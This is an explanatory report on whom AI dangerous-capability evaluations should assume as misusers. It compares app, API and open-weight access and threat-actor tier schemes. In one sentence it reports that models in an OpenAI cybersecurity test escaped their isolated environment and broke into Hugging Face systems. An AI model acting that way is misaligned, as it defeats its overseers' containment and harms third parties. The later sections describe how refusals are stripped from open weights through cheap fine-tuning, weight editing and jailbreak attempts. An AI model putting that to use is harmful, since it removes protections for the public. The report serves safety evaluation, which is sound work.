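# Whom AI safety evaluations should represent: users of open weights, APIs and consumer apps

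## What do open weights, APIs and consumer apps each let a user do?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests how far an AI model could help somebody do serious harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks. Developers and government institutes usually run these tests before a release and use the results to decide whether to release the model, to whom and with what protections. The test's designers have to assume a particular kind of user, because a novice typing into a chat window and a team of engineers with their own servers can get very different things out of the same model. How a company releases the model strongly affects which of them will try to use it.

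A language model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, that turn an input into an output. The developer sets the weights through training, and anyone who has them can run the model. A company can keep the weights on its own servers and let people send in requests, which makes the model hosted, or publish them for download, which makes it open-weight. News reports often call open-weight models "open source", though most developers don't publish the training data or code. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a scale of release options, from models that outsiders cannot access to models with public weights, data and code.

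A safeguard is anything that keeps a model from giving harmful help. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests. This training changes the weights, so anyone who downloads a model also gets the refusal training. Providers of hosted models also use classifiers (smaller AI systems that read requests and answers and block the harmful ones), log what people ask, and ban users. The provider's logging and bans don't cover downloaded copies.

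A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer requests its developer trained it to refuse. In a fine-tuning attack, the attacker trains the model's weights further on chosen examples until it stops refusing or gains a harmful skill. An open-weight model without its refusals is called an uncensored model, and whoever removed them can post it online for others to download.

### The access modes

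| Access mode | Who gets in | What the user controls | What the provider can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer app | Anyone with an account, often free of charge | The wording of messages; attempts, up to a usage limit | Set instructions and tools, filter, log, ban, patch, withdraw |
| API | Developers in supported countries; some models need proof of identity | Instructions, tools, automated attempts | Filter, log, ban, patch, withdraw |
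| API with fine-tuning | Customers whom the provider admits to the service | The same, plus training examples | The same, plus screen or refuse training jobs |
| Vetted access | Users whose identity or purpose the provider has checked | Much the same as an API user, often with fewer safeguards in the way | The same, plus strike a user off the list |
| Open weights | Anyone who can download the files and find hardware to run them | Everything, including the weights | Very little |

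Consumer apps are accessible to the most people. According to Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Release*, developers and hosting platforms offer free, limited use of most popular models through a chat interface, and a good interface removes the need for technical skill. This applies equally to malicious users with little computer literacy. App users control little beyond what they type. The provider writes the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before the user's first message), decides which tools the model may use, and limits the number of requests.

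An API, or programming interface, lets a developer's software send requests to the hosted model. The developer writes the system prompt, connects tools, and can send a thousand variations of one request overnight. Repeated attempts help attackers get past safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report*'s Second Key Update (2025) put the success rate of sophisticated attackers at around half when they had ten attempts. Developers can also build products on the model, so the person typing may be someone the provider has never dealt with.

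An API user may be an identified company or a person the provider knows little about, because sign-up rules vary. OpenAI's *Supported Countries and Territories* lists where the company allows API use and states that use elsewhere may lead to a block or suspension. According to *API Organization Verification*, the company also asks for a government-issued ID, a selfie or business documents for some models and features, but applicants who fail the check keep the access they already had.

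Some providers let API customers fine-tune a hosted model. The customer uploads examples, and the provider trains a private version on them while keeping the weights on its own servers. This makes hosted models less distinct from open ones, because customers can use the training to weaken refusals. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page lists 7 May 2026 as the date self-serve fine-tuning closes to new organisations and 6 January 2027 as the date it closes to new jobs from all remaining customers. Models that customers have already tuned will run until OpenAI retires the base model. Microsoft has offered hosted fine-tuning to subscribers to its Azure cloud service.

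Vetted access is hosted access for users whom the provider has checked. It lets the provider vary the safeguards by user, which only a host can do. In June 2026 the AI company Anthropic released one underlying model under two names, as described in its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Claude Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards, and Claude Mythos 5, for a small group of trusted partners in defensive cybersecurity, had fewer. OpenAI also requires organisations to register before using its models most capable of security exploits, according to DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

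A user of open weights controls everything in the table's third column: the system prompt, the tools, the number of attempts, further training, and the weights themselves. A developer can publish filters alongside the weights, but Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, call them trivial to disable for anyone with access to the model. Still, the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* lists protection against accidents and unsophisticated misusers among the filters' benefits.

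Open-weight models can be free to download but expensive to run. Solaiman and colleagues calculated that running Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model from Meta, on one's own premises took at least eight specialised Nvidia chips, which cost about $200,000 at early-2025 prices, not including servers. Renting machines by the hour avoids most of that cost, and small models derived from larger ones run on a personal computer. Hosting companies also offer open-weight models through chat windows and APIs. Publishing weights therefore adds users who run the model themselves, while others can still use it through an app or API. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about misuse, that one release exposes the model to every class of actor, with no way to exclude some of them.

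### Why nobody can take weights back

A provider can withdraw a hosted model, change its safeguards and restore it within weeks, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in mid-2026. On 12 June, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everybody. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* describes Fable 5 as a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". The company then trained a new classifier, which blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocked more harmless coding requests than before. Fable 5 returned to general use on 1 July.

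Casper and colleagues contrast two OpenAI releases. When an April 2025 update made the hosted model GPT-4o excessively flattering and prone to encourage self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not do this with its open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading from Hugging Face more than three million times a month.

Platforms can delete their copies of a dangerous open-weight model, which Bengio and colleagues regard as a significant barrier to casual misusers. Anyone who kept a copy can still run it or post it elsewhere, and a corrected version helps only where users install it. A company can publish the weights of a hosted model at any time but cannot reverse that decision. Theft can have the same effect as publication, though Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case as of December 2025.

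Some developers respond by releasing in stages. The Chinese company Z.ai first gave its model GLM-5.3 to selected security partners and held back the weights for two weeks of testing, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). API access came before the weights. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used the model once the weights were public. Tse and colleagues, some of whom work at Z.ai, present this release as an example of good practice. The delay gave the company time to find problems but did not limit who could obtain the model afterwards.

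### Reaching, eliciting and using

To do harm with a model, a person has to reach it, elicit the dangerous behaviour, and use the result. Reaching the model requires an account or a running copy. Eliciting the behaviour means getting past any safeguards and getting the model to show what it can do, through prompting, tools, repeated attempts or further training. Using the result to cause damage may take materials, equipment, manual skill, money or access to the target.

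Suppose a company offers the same model in its app and as a download, and a man with no laboratory training wants help growing a pathogen. In the app, he needs an account, which the company can close, and he has to word his requests to get past refusals and classifiers while the company keeps a record. With the download, he needs a large enough computer, owned or rented. He can then try as often as he likes, retrain the model or look for an uncensored copy, and the company cannot cut him off. Whichever he uses, he still needs the materials, equipment and practical skill to carry out the instructions.

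The access mode thus mainly affects reaching and eliciting a behaviour. Cyberattacks are a partial exception, because a model that operates software tools can carry out parts of an attack itself, which makes eliciting the behaviour and using it almost one act. Axios reported in August 2026 that researchers at Dream had found an automated attack on Taiwan's government that used open-source AI agents. The provider of a hosted model may notice such an attack and stop it midway, but the developer of a downloaded model cannot see it.

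People who are good at getting answers from an AI model may not be good at using them, and vice versa. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes a hypothetical radicalised graduate researcher who has advanced training in microbiology and a university laboratory, but has used AI only through basic consumer interfaces. This person could do a great deal with a good answer but might struggle to get one from a model with safeguards. The paper's other example, a five-person criminal group, uses AI systems fairly well but knows little about its target. Ranking threat actors by a single measure of skill would hide this difference.

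### Uplift and marginal risk

Uplift is how much better people do at a harmful task with the model than without it. Researchers measure it by comparing a group given the model with a similar group given only ordinary resources, such as web search. Zhang describes a March 2026 trial by Scale AI, SecureBio, the University of Oxford and UC Berkeley, in which novices with several leading models were about four times as accurate on biosecurity knowledge tasks as novices with web search alone. Because the trial tested knowledge, it is better evidence of whether novices can get good answers than of whether they can do the lab work that would have to follow.

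Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds to what people can already do with existing models and tools. A new model may give novices large uplift over web search but add little marginal risk if an equally capable model is already available for download. Anthropic made a similar argument about the Amazon bypass. It said that weaker models found the same software flaws, and that every model it tested, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could reproduce the one working demonstration of an exploit. The measure's weakness is that its baseline changes as new models are released. Bengio and colleagues warn that a series of releases, each adding only a little risk, can add up to a large increase in total risk.

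### Three meanings of "evaluation population"

Strictly, the evaluation population is the people whose abilities and behaviour an evaluation is meant to represent. In work on misuse, these are the people the evaluator worries about. Companies describe them in their safety policies, with varying precision. Zhang reports that OpenAI's policy refers to "novice" actors with a basic relevant technical background. The phrase can also suggest the participants researchers recruit for an uplift trial, but many evaluations have no participants. Instead, testers work on the model themselves, and their effort to elicit its capabilities represents a misuser's effort. A tester who gives the model five tries at a task assumes a less patient or poorer adversary than one who gives it a hundred.

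An evaluation's participants and methods can fail to match the users it is meant to represent without anyone noticing. If the concern is Zhang's graduate researcher but the participants are second-year undergraduates, the trial will mostly measure how well the model supplies knowledge that the researcher already has. Zhang suggests recruiting people with doctoral-level expertise and testing the model's help with planning instead. Testers can also put in too little or too much effort for the users in question. Testers who only type prompts into a model that is about to become downloadable will understate what a team with the weights could get from it. If they fine-tune a model that the public will use only through an app, they may measure abilities that no app user can reach.

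With open weights, though, it may be right for the testers to be more skilled than the participants. Tse and colleagues point out that ordinary users don't need to modify a model themselves, because a professional team can remove the safeguards and re-release the model for them to run. An evaluator worried about that route would want experts to elicit the model's capabilities and novices to try to use the result.

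## How are threat actors sorted by skill and resources?

Evaluators cannot test a model against every person who might misuse it, so they usually group possible misusers into tiers by skill, knowledge, money, organisation or time. Researchers designed the existing schemes for different purposes, such as protecting servers, exchanging reports about hackers or deciding whether to publish a model, and a tier that works well for one purpose can mislead when used for another.

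### RAND's levels, made for theft

RAND (2024), a US research organisation, studied what a company must do to stop attackers from stealing a model's weights. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 methods of attack. They and the experts then estimated how feasible each method was for operations at five levels of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints the definitions of these levels and applies them to the theft of unpublished research methods.

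| Level | RAND's label | People | Time | Budget, up to | What they start with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempts | One, with limited professional expertise | Several days | $1,000 | Nothing |
| OC2 | Professional opportunistic efforts | One, broadly capable in information security | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure |
| OC3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, or an insider's access |
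| OC4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100, from several professions | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources |
| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades |

The levels describe operations rather than people, so the same capable hacking group counts as OC2 when it sends out untargeted attacks and may count as OC3 when it spends months on one victim.

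RAND acknowledges that it combined funding, expertise, workforce, access and infrastructure into a single scale, on which each level includes the capacities of all the levels below. That suits a company choosing its defences, because measures that stop a foreign intelligence agency should also stop most amateurs. The scale fits worst at OC3, which groups a ten-person criminal gang with a disgruntled employee. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues explain that the two share a level because defending against them takes a comparable investment. This grouping is useful to a security team, but it does not show what the gang or the employee could do with a model.

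The people a developer worries about as users may not be capable of stealing the model's weights. Google DeepMind's safety policy says that, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the "low to medium resourced actors" likely to gain most from a model's help are unlikely to pose a substantial threat of theft at OC3. Theft stops being a concern once a developer publishes the weights, since, as RAND notes, securing particular copies of a model has no value when anyone can download it.

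### Skill and resources as separate labels

Cybersecurity analysts already had a scheme that rated skill and resources separately. Structured Threat Information Expression (STIX) is a standard language that governments and companies use to exchange reports about attackers. Its seven levels of sophistication are none, minimal, intermediate, advanced, expert, innovator and strategic, and they range from a complete novice to an attacker who can plant vulnerabilities in other people's supply chains. According to *Threat Actor Sophistication*, a page of the standard's text, resource level has its own vocabulary because a highly skilled attacker may have very few resources, while one with minimal skill may have the resources of an organised crime ring. RAND's single scale has no natural place for either kind of attacker.

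Analysts usually apply STIX labels to attackers someone has already observed, but an evaluator testing a model before release has to describe people who haven't acted yet. Zhang built a taxonomy for that purpose, dated June 2026, in which the evaluator rates an imagined misuser on six attributes. Infrastructure has four tiers and the other attributes have five each, for a total of 29 tiers.

| Attribute | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
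|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication with AI (S) | Prompts models through existing interfaces | Runs and controls their own model | Builds workflows and infrastructure around models | Alters weights directly | Makes breakthroughs |
| Prior domain knowledge (P) | None that is relevant | Knows concepts, can follow protocols | Has some specific expertise, can plan an approach | Works and troubleshoots independently | Has intuitive mastery |
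| Organisational capacity (C) | One person or a small cluster | A few people with an informal leader | Leaders and defined roles | Central command | An institution that manages its knowledge |
| Operational infrastructure (I) | Publicly available resources | Restricted or institutional access | Self-controlled, purpose-built facilities | Large-scale, sustained facilities | – |
| Financial capacity (F) | Under $1,000 | $1,000 to $50,000 | $50,000 to $1 million | $1 million to $10 million | Over $10 million |
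| Time horizon (T) | Under a day | A day to a week | A week to a month | One to six months | Over six months |

Zhang adapted the sophistication tiers from STIX and took the organisational tiers mainly from a typology that an earlier researcher applied to 254 cases in a terrorism database. Zhang based the knowledge tiers on theories of how people acquire skill, including tacit skill that they can't learn from written instructions.

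Zhang based the money tiers on what attackers have spent. The main source is a study of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all of which cost $50,000 or less in 2026 prices. The attacks of 11 September 2001 cost roughly $900,000, which puts them in the third tier. The costs range from no more than $75 for the 2010 stabbing of a British member of parliament to about $69 million for the nerve-gas programme of the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo. Zhang then checked the tier boundaries against current prices. A consumer subscription to a leading model falls in the lowest tier, and large-scale malicious fine-tuning of an open model falls in the fourth.

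The evidence is fairly good for small plots but limited for expensive ones, and Zhang calls the top tier preliminary. Almost all of the evidence comes from attacks carried out without AI. An evaluator can use it to estimate how much money a small cell is likely to have, but not how much of that money the cell would spend on running a model.

The time tiers are based on two datasets that measure different things. The first covers terrorism in the United States from 1980 to 2016. Of its 1,360 cases, 272 had usable information on planning time, and Zhang divides those 272 into quarters with breaks at 20, 95 and 285 days. The second, from the security company Mandiant, records how long intruders stayed in a network before anyone detected them. The median in 2025 was 14 days, and about 42% of intrusions lasted a week or less.

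Zhang treats both datasets as rough proxies, since the terrorism data track preparation and the intrusion data track attacks already under way. The length of an intrusion also depends on how alert the victim is, so a short one may be poor evidence of the attacker's patience. The tier boundaries of a day, a week, a month and six months don't match the quarters in the terrorism data. Zhang made the shortest tiers narrow because AI tools may speed up attacks, which can't be tested with either dataset.

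### What developers' policies call a novice

Zhang wrote the taxonomy partly because companies describe threat actors so loosely. It draws on a survey of the twelve leading developers that had published safety policies by 21 April 2026. The survey collects every description of a threat actor in connection with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

At the low end, the Emirati company G42 refers to an "individual with only introductory biology experience". For biology, Amazon refers to "a non-subject matter expert", which could also describe a physics professor. Anthropic gives "undergraduate STEM degrees" (degrees in science, technology, engineering or mathematics) as an example of a basic technical background. Microsoft gives "STEM education" as an example of medium skill, so the same graduate could be a beginner under Anthropic's policy and an intermediate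 under Microsoft's.

The descriptions of actors' resources are even vaguer. Microsoft writes of "a well-resourced and expert actor", Meta of "a well-resourced group of high-skilled actors", and Google DeepMind of "well-resourced state actors", but none of them specifies a budget. "Well-resourced" could cover a wide range of budgets. RAND places "well-resourced terrorist organizations" in OC3, with up to $1 million for an operation, while a state's top-priority operation can cost up to $1 billion.

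The coding company Magic gives the most specific description of the twelve, a malicious actor at the level of a talented computer science undergraduate "spending 3 months and $1m in compute". Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia describe no threat actor in either domain. Zhang adds that major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax have largely not published descriptions, although they can do the least about misuse after a release.

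In most of these policies, the company promises to add safeguards or hold a model back if the model can give a certain kind of person a certain amount of help. Two companies can both report that a model gives novices no significant help but mean different people by "novices".

### Coding two imaginary attackers

Zhang demonstrates the taxonomy on two invented attackers, the radicalised graduate researcher and the five-person criminal group described earlier. The researcher's profile is a list of six tiers, [S2, P3, C1, I2, F1, T4], and the group's is [S3, P2, C2, I3, F3, T2].

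Most of the researcher's codes follow from the description. Graduate training in microbiology fits P3, which requires enough expertise to plan an approach, though a student with long laboratory experience might merit P4. Working alone is C1, access to a shared university laboratory is I2, very little money is F1, and several months of preparation is T4. But S2, the code for AI skill, doesn't fit. It means someone who runs and controls their own model, while Zhang describes the researcher as having "minimal experience with AI systems beyond the basic consumer interfaces", which is S1 by the taxonomy's definitions.

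A one-tier difference changes which access mode the evaluator must consider, because an S1 researcher depends on an app, while an S2 researcher can run a downloaded model out of the provider's reach. Zhang recommends matching the testers' effort to this attribute, using prompt-based jailbreaks for the lowest tier and methods such as fine-tuning for people who can alter weights. An evaluator who copied the vector without reading the description would prepare for a more capable AI user than Zhang had in mind.

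Two of the criminal group's codes have similar problems. Its members have "intermediate technical fluency with AI systems", but Zhang codes them S3 rather than S2, the tier the taxonomy calls "Intermediate". They also work from rented infrastructure, but Zhang codes them I3, which is for people who own and control their facilities so that no third party can cut them off. Commercially available computing power appears in the definition of I1. The remaining codes look sound: five people under informal leadership (C2), limited knowledge of the target (P2), moderate funds (F3) and a short time horizon (T2).

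So three of the twelve codes conflict with the definitions, even though the person applying the tiers had also written them. Evaluators at different companies would probably disagree more often. Zhang checked the taxonomy against thirteen conditions for a good classification, including conciseness and tiers that don't overlap, but none of them covers whether two people would code the same attacker alike. That would be easy to test. The taxonomy also lets an evaluator give a range, and S1–S2 would have been a more accurate code for the researcher.

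### Sorting by what people can do to a model

Tse and colleagues, writing for the safety organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.ai, sort actors mainly by how far they can modify a downloaded model. Ordinary users do not modify the weights and rely on existing software, published jailbreaks and other ready-made tools. Skilled developers can fine-tune or edit a model on a single machine with public tools. Professional teams can fully retrain a model and build agents around it. Well-resourced actors have the expertise, private data, money and computing power of a model developer.

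The framework is for deciding how dangerous a model can be before its developer should stop publishing the weights. Z.ai publishes weights itself, so it has a commercial interest in where that limit is set. The framework still argues for stricter capability limits on open models than on hosted ones, which goes against that interest.

The four types don't account for expertise in biology or hacking, so a virologist and a teenager are both ordinary users if neither can modify a model. The types also don't match Zhang's tiers exactly. Tse and colleagues expect ordinary users to download an altered model and run it, but in Zhang's taxonomy anyone who runs their own model is above the lowest tier. That rule may also explain why the graduate researcher was coded S2. Whether running a model requires skill is an empirical question, and the answer changes as the software gets easier to use.

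### What kind of help each attacker gets

*Threat Models* (2024), from the AI security company Irregular, also sorts cyberattackers by expertise, but adds a second dimension, the type of uplift. An "expertise upgrade" lets people do something they could not do before, and a "scale upgrade" lets them do more of it. The third type, "3rd party tool creation", consists mostly of automated attack tools.

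The expertise column gives a different concern for each type of attacker. A non-technical person might cause harm once they already have access to a system, and a technical person without security expertise might run an attack from start to finish. A specialised criminal group might reach well-defended targets. A cybersecurity expert might run the kind of long, covert intrusion usually associated with states, and a state might find entirely new forms of attack. In the scale column, the concern for the criminal group is personalised phishing on a mass scale, which needs no new skill.

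An evaluator who tests only whether a model can teach beginners to hack would miss that last case. Irregular's grid gives no budgets or headcounts and doesn't define its levels of expertise, so it is better for choosing what to test than for deciding who counts as an expert. The grid is also not fully independent of RAND's scheme, because Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, co-wrote the RAND report, according to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*.

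The grid's last row is for an AI model acting on its own, which no tier of human skill describes. In July 2026, models in an OpenAI cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models.

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), starts with a particular harm and considers how far a particular actor is from being able to cause it. It describes the point at which the harm becomes feasible for that actor as a gate, with a ladder leading up to it. Every actor already has some of the rungs, such as expertise, money, materials or staff. AI adds more, and the distance to harm is the rungs still missing.

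On this view, how dangerous a model is depends on who uses it. An explanation of uranium enrichment doesn't bring a novice with no centrifuges or uranium much closer to a bomb, but a state with a civilian nuclear programme may lack only some of the knowledge. CSIS gives a biological example from August 2026, when researchers used AI to design thousands of genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, tested nearly 300 and obtained 16 that worked. They needed expert staff, specially tuned models, DNA synthesis and extensive laboratory screening, so the advance helps a well-equipped laboratory far more than an amateur.

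CSIS wants evaluators to compare what novices, experts, organisations and states can each do with and without a model. This comes closer to what a developer needs to know than any ranking of attackers does, but CSIS offers no unit for measuring the difference a model makes. Picturing capability as a ladder can also mislead, because it makes knowledge and materials look interchangeable, when more knowledge can't replace a missing supply of uranium.

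### Where tiers mislead

Ranking attackers on a single scale works only if an attacker who is stronger than another in one respect is at least as strong in the others, which is untrue of Zhang's researcher and criminals. Work that Zhang cites from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience avoids this problem for biological misuse by using separate scales for people's ability to do AI research, train models, customise them and do biology.

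Zhang's separate scales for six attributes allow 12,500 profiles (five attributes have five tiers and one has four), and no company will test more than a handful. The attributes also affect one another. Money can buy computing time, laboratory space or a skilled accomplice, so a wealthy amateur may not stay in the lowest tiers for long. Zhang cites work by the UK AI Security Institute in which larger budgets for running a model were associated with higher success on cyber tasks. AI also makes real attackers harder to place in a tier, because investigators can no longer infer their skill from how sophisticated an operation looks.

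To choose among thousands of profiles, an evaluator needs to know which attackers are common and which of them want to do harm. Most of the schemes leave both out. Zhang defines the attributes as capacities, so the researcher's extremism appears in the description but not in the vector. A peaceful graduate student with the same training, laboratory access and money would get nearly the same codes. RAND's feasibility scores consider whether an attacker would be willing to use a method, but only for attackers who have already set out to steal the weights. A scheme can record intent separately, as STIX does. OASIS's *STIX2.0 Draft1 Objects*, an early draft of the standard, lists vocabularies for motivation and objective alongside those for skill and resources, though an attacker's motivation and objective are much easier to fill in after an attack than before one.

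The number of attempts can matter as much as the attackers' skill. RAND's scores estimate the chance that a single operation succeeds, and RAND warns that the chance of at least one success rises with the number of attempts. If each amateur attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, a hundred attempts would produce at least one success about 63% of the time, even though an evaluator who looked at one typical amateur would call the risk negligible.

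*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) includes both the number of attackers and their skill in one calculation. It models nine kinds of cyberattack, some of them labelled with RAND's levels, such as ransomware from an OC3 group. In simplified form, the expected damage in a year is the number of attackers, times the attempts each makes, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, times the damage from a success. An attacker's level mostly informs the estimate of the chance of success, and perhaps the estimate of the damage.

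The researchers estimated that the AI systems of 2025 raised the risk in seven of the nine scenarios, with no single factor accounting for most of the increase. AI did not consistently help low-level attackers more than high-level ones, or the reverse. That counts against treating the novice as the default threat, at least in cybersecurity, but the evidence is weak. Nine human experts estimated one scenario, and language models role-playing experts estimated the rest. The researchers advise against basing decisions on the exact figures. The human experts also disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about chances of success, which may be one reason tier schemes leave numbers out.

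Zhang defends explicit tiers mainly because they make results comparable. Two laboratories can appear to measure the same risk while assuming different attackers, and readers can't tell. Zhang cites ratings of companies' environmental and social records, where the scores of six major agencies correlated at only 0.38 to 0.71, partly because the agencies rated different attributes. If every developer filled in the same six-field profile before testing, readers could see where developers disagreed about which attackers to worry about. Zhang proposes that outside auditors check the profiles and file them in a public register with the results.

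The coding errors weaken this argument, since results are comparable only if different evaluators apply the tiers in the same way. But the errors also partly support it. Zhang defined S1 and S2, so a reader can see that the graduate researcher belongs in S1 and correct for the mistake, which would not be possible with a policy that only says "well-resourced".

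## Who can remove the safeguards from a downloaded model?

Zhang puts anyone who alters a model's weights in the fourth of five tiers of AI skill. But the skill an attacker needs depends on what they want to change. Removing refusals lets a model output information it already contains, while adding a dangerous skill means training it to do something new. Researchers have removed refusals for less than $200, but when OpenAI studied how an attacker might add skills to its open-weight model gpt-oss, it assumed the attacker had a computing budget of at least $1 million.

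### Removing refusals

Refusal training comes late, after a model has learned most of what it knows, and it mainly changes how the model responds. The knowledge stays in the weights. An attacker can undo the training by fine-tuning the model on harmful requests paired with helpful answers. They can also edit the weights directly to suppress the internal pattern behind refusals, which requires no further training. In 2023 Simon Lermen and two colleagues used one graphics card and less than $200 to cut the refusal rate of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to about 1%. (Parameters are the individual numbers that make up the weights.)

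*TamperBench* (Hossain, Tseng and colleagues, 2026) is a much broader test, covering 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters. The researchers attacked each model in nine ways, trying up to 40 settings for each attack. An AI grader then scored the altered models' answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with higher scores for answers that complied and were more specific and convincing. Among versions that kept at least 90% of their original score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning, all 21 models scored above 0.74 under the most effective attack.

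LoRA, a cheaper method that trains only a small set of added weights, did almost as well as harmful fine-tuning of all the weights. Their average scores were 0.81 and 0.82, where higher means less safe. Larger models were no safer. After LoRA training on 64 examples, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 scored 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion version.

These scores are better evidence that a model will comply than that its answers are dangerous, because a grader can give a high score to an answer that would fail in a laboratory. Careless tampering can also damage a model. When Hossain and colleagues dropped the 90% rule and pushed Qwen3-8B towards the highest possible score, its accuracy on the general test fell from 59% to 18%. An attacker who doesn't check for this loss may end up with a model that complies with every request but is much less accurate.

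Some people weaken a model's refusals by accident. Two of the nine "attacks" used only harmless training data but still made the models more willing to answer harmful requests, with little loss of ability.

Developers have tried to build refusals that survive tampering. Hossain and colleagues applied seven such defences to three models, and none withstood every attack while leaving the model useful. The defences did better against a weaker attack, limited to 64 training steps on data that was 2% harmful. A tuned version of one defence, Booster, cut Qwen3-8B's harmfulness score after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07. But the tuned defences still left scores of at least 0.82 after full-strength fine-tuning. They may therefore protect a business whose fine-tuning data contains a few harmful examples, but not stop someone determined to remove the refusals.

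*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) offers the explanation that these defences leave the harmful knowledge in the model. Two attacks that involved no fine-tuning succeeded 16–97% of the time on defended models, compared with less than 10% without them.

In cybersecurity, a downloaded model may already comply with harmful requests, leaving users no refusals to remove. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, days before the planned release of its weights. According to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive operations or trying to write exploits (code that takes advantage of software flaws). In one of ten attempts,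 it completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average it reached step 17, while the most capable American models reached step 28.5. The network had no active defenders, so the result applies more to small, poorly protected businesses than to well-guarded ones.

### How the gap grows with scale

Removing refusals matters more when a model can answer more hazardous questions correctly. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) measures this effect as the safety gap, which is the difference in "effective dangerous capability" between a released model and the same model without its safeguards. Effective dangerous capability is the model's accuracy on a test of hazardous knowledge multiplied by the share of dangerous requests it answers.

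The biology tests covered five Llama 3 models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters. Accuracy on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological weapons, rose from about 55% for the smallest model to about 85% for the largest. Removing safeguards hardly changed accuracy, but it raised compliance from under 5% in most of the original models to as much as 95%. If the smallest and largest models both complied 95% of the time, their effective dangerous capability (accuracy multiplied by compliance) would be about 0.52 and 0.81. Most of the original models stayed below 0.05, so an evaluator who tested only the released versions would have seen almost no increase in danger with size.

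The researchers found the same pattern in a second family, Qwen 2.5, but two families are a small sample. The measure also assumes that a model which answers harmless test questions correctly will answer dangerous requests equally well. Models can also gain points on WMDP-Bio without knowing the answers. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, and the smallest model's 55% is only nine points higher. If such guessing inflates the small models' scores more than the large ones', the true gap may grow faster than these figures suggest.

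Larger models also lost less quality when the researchers removed their safeguards by fine-tuning. Losses on harmless trivia questions ranged from 10 to 30 percentage points. Directly editing the weights caused little loss at any size.

In July 2025, Dombrowski and colleagues found no public sign that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested their open-weight models with the safeguards removed. OpenAI published such a test the following month.

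### Adding skill: the gpt-oss study

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to make it as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity by fine-tuning it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) calls this malicious fine-tuning. It assumes an attacker who understands machine learning, can collect specialised data and has a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but can't build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. The attacker also has good infrastructure for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. OpenAI used its own best training methods, which few outsiders with that budget could match.

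Rewarding the model for complying with unsafe requests reduced its refusals to nearly zero, and the model kept its ability on general tests.

They then trained gpt-oss on biology, using a web browser and a mixture of public and internal datasets. One internal dataset covered tacit laboratory knowledge. To improve the model's weakest area, they used o3, another OpenAI model, to insert errors into laboratory protocols and trained gpt-oss to find them. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, hacking puzzles from competitions. It had a command line, standard security tools and a browser that blocked sites with the solutions.

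The researchers compared the result with o3 and, in biology, with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. For the biology tests they used a version of o3 without refusals, to represent what an attacker might get by jailbreaking a hosted model. They did not fine-tune the open-weight competitors in the same way.

The largest gain in biology came on a test of long written answers about creating biological threats. The released model scored zero because it refused to answer, but the fine-tuned version exceeded the human expert baseline of about 20%. On a multiple-choice test of tacit knowledge, it finished one point above o3. Zhang puts gpt-oss 1.2 points below o3 on that test, presumably before the extra training. The fine-tuned model scored below o3 on OpenAI's other biology tests, and it fell short of human experts at finding errors in protocols, even though the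 training targeted that skill. In separate tests with the nonprofit SecureBio, it performed about as well as o3 on average and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing.

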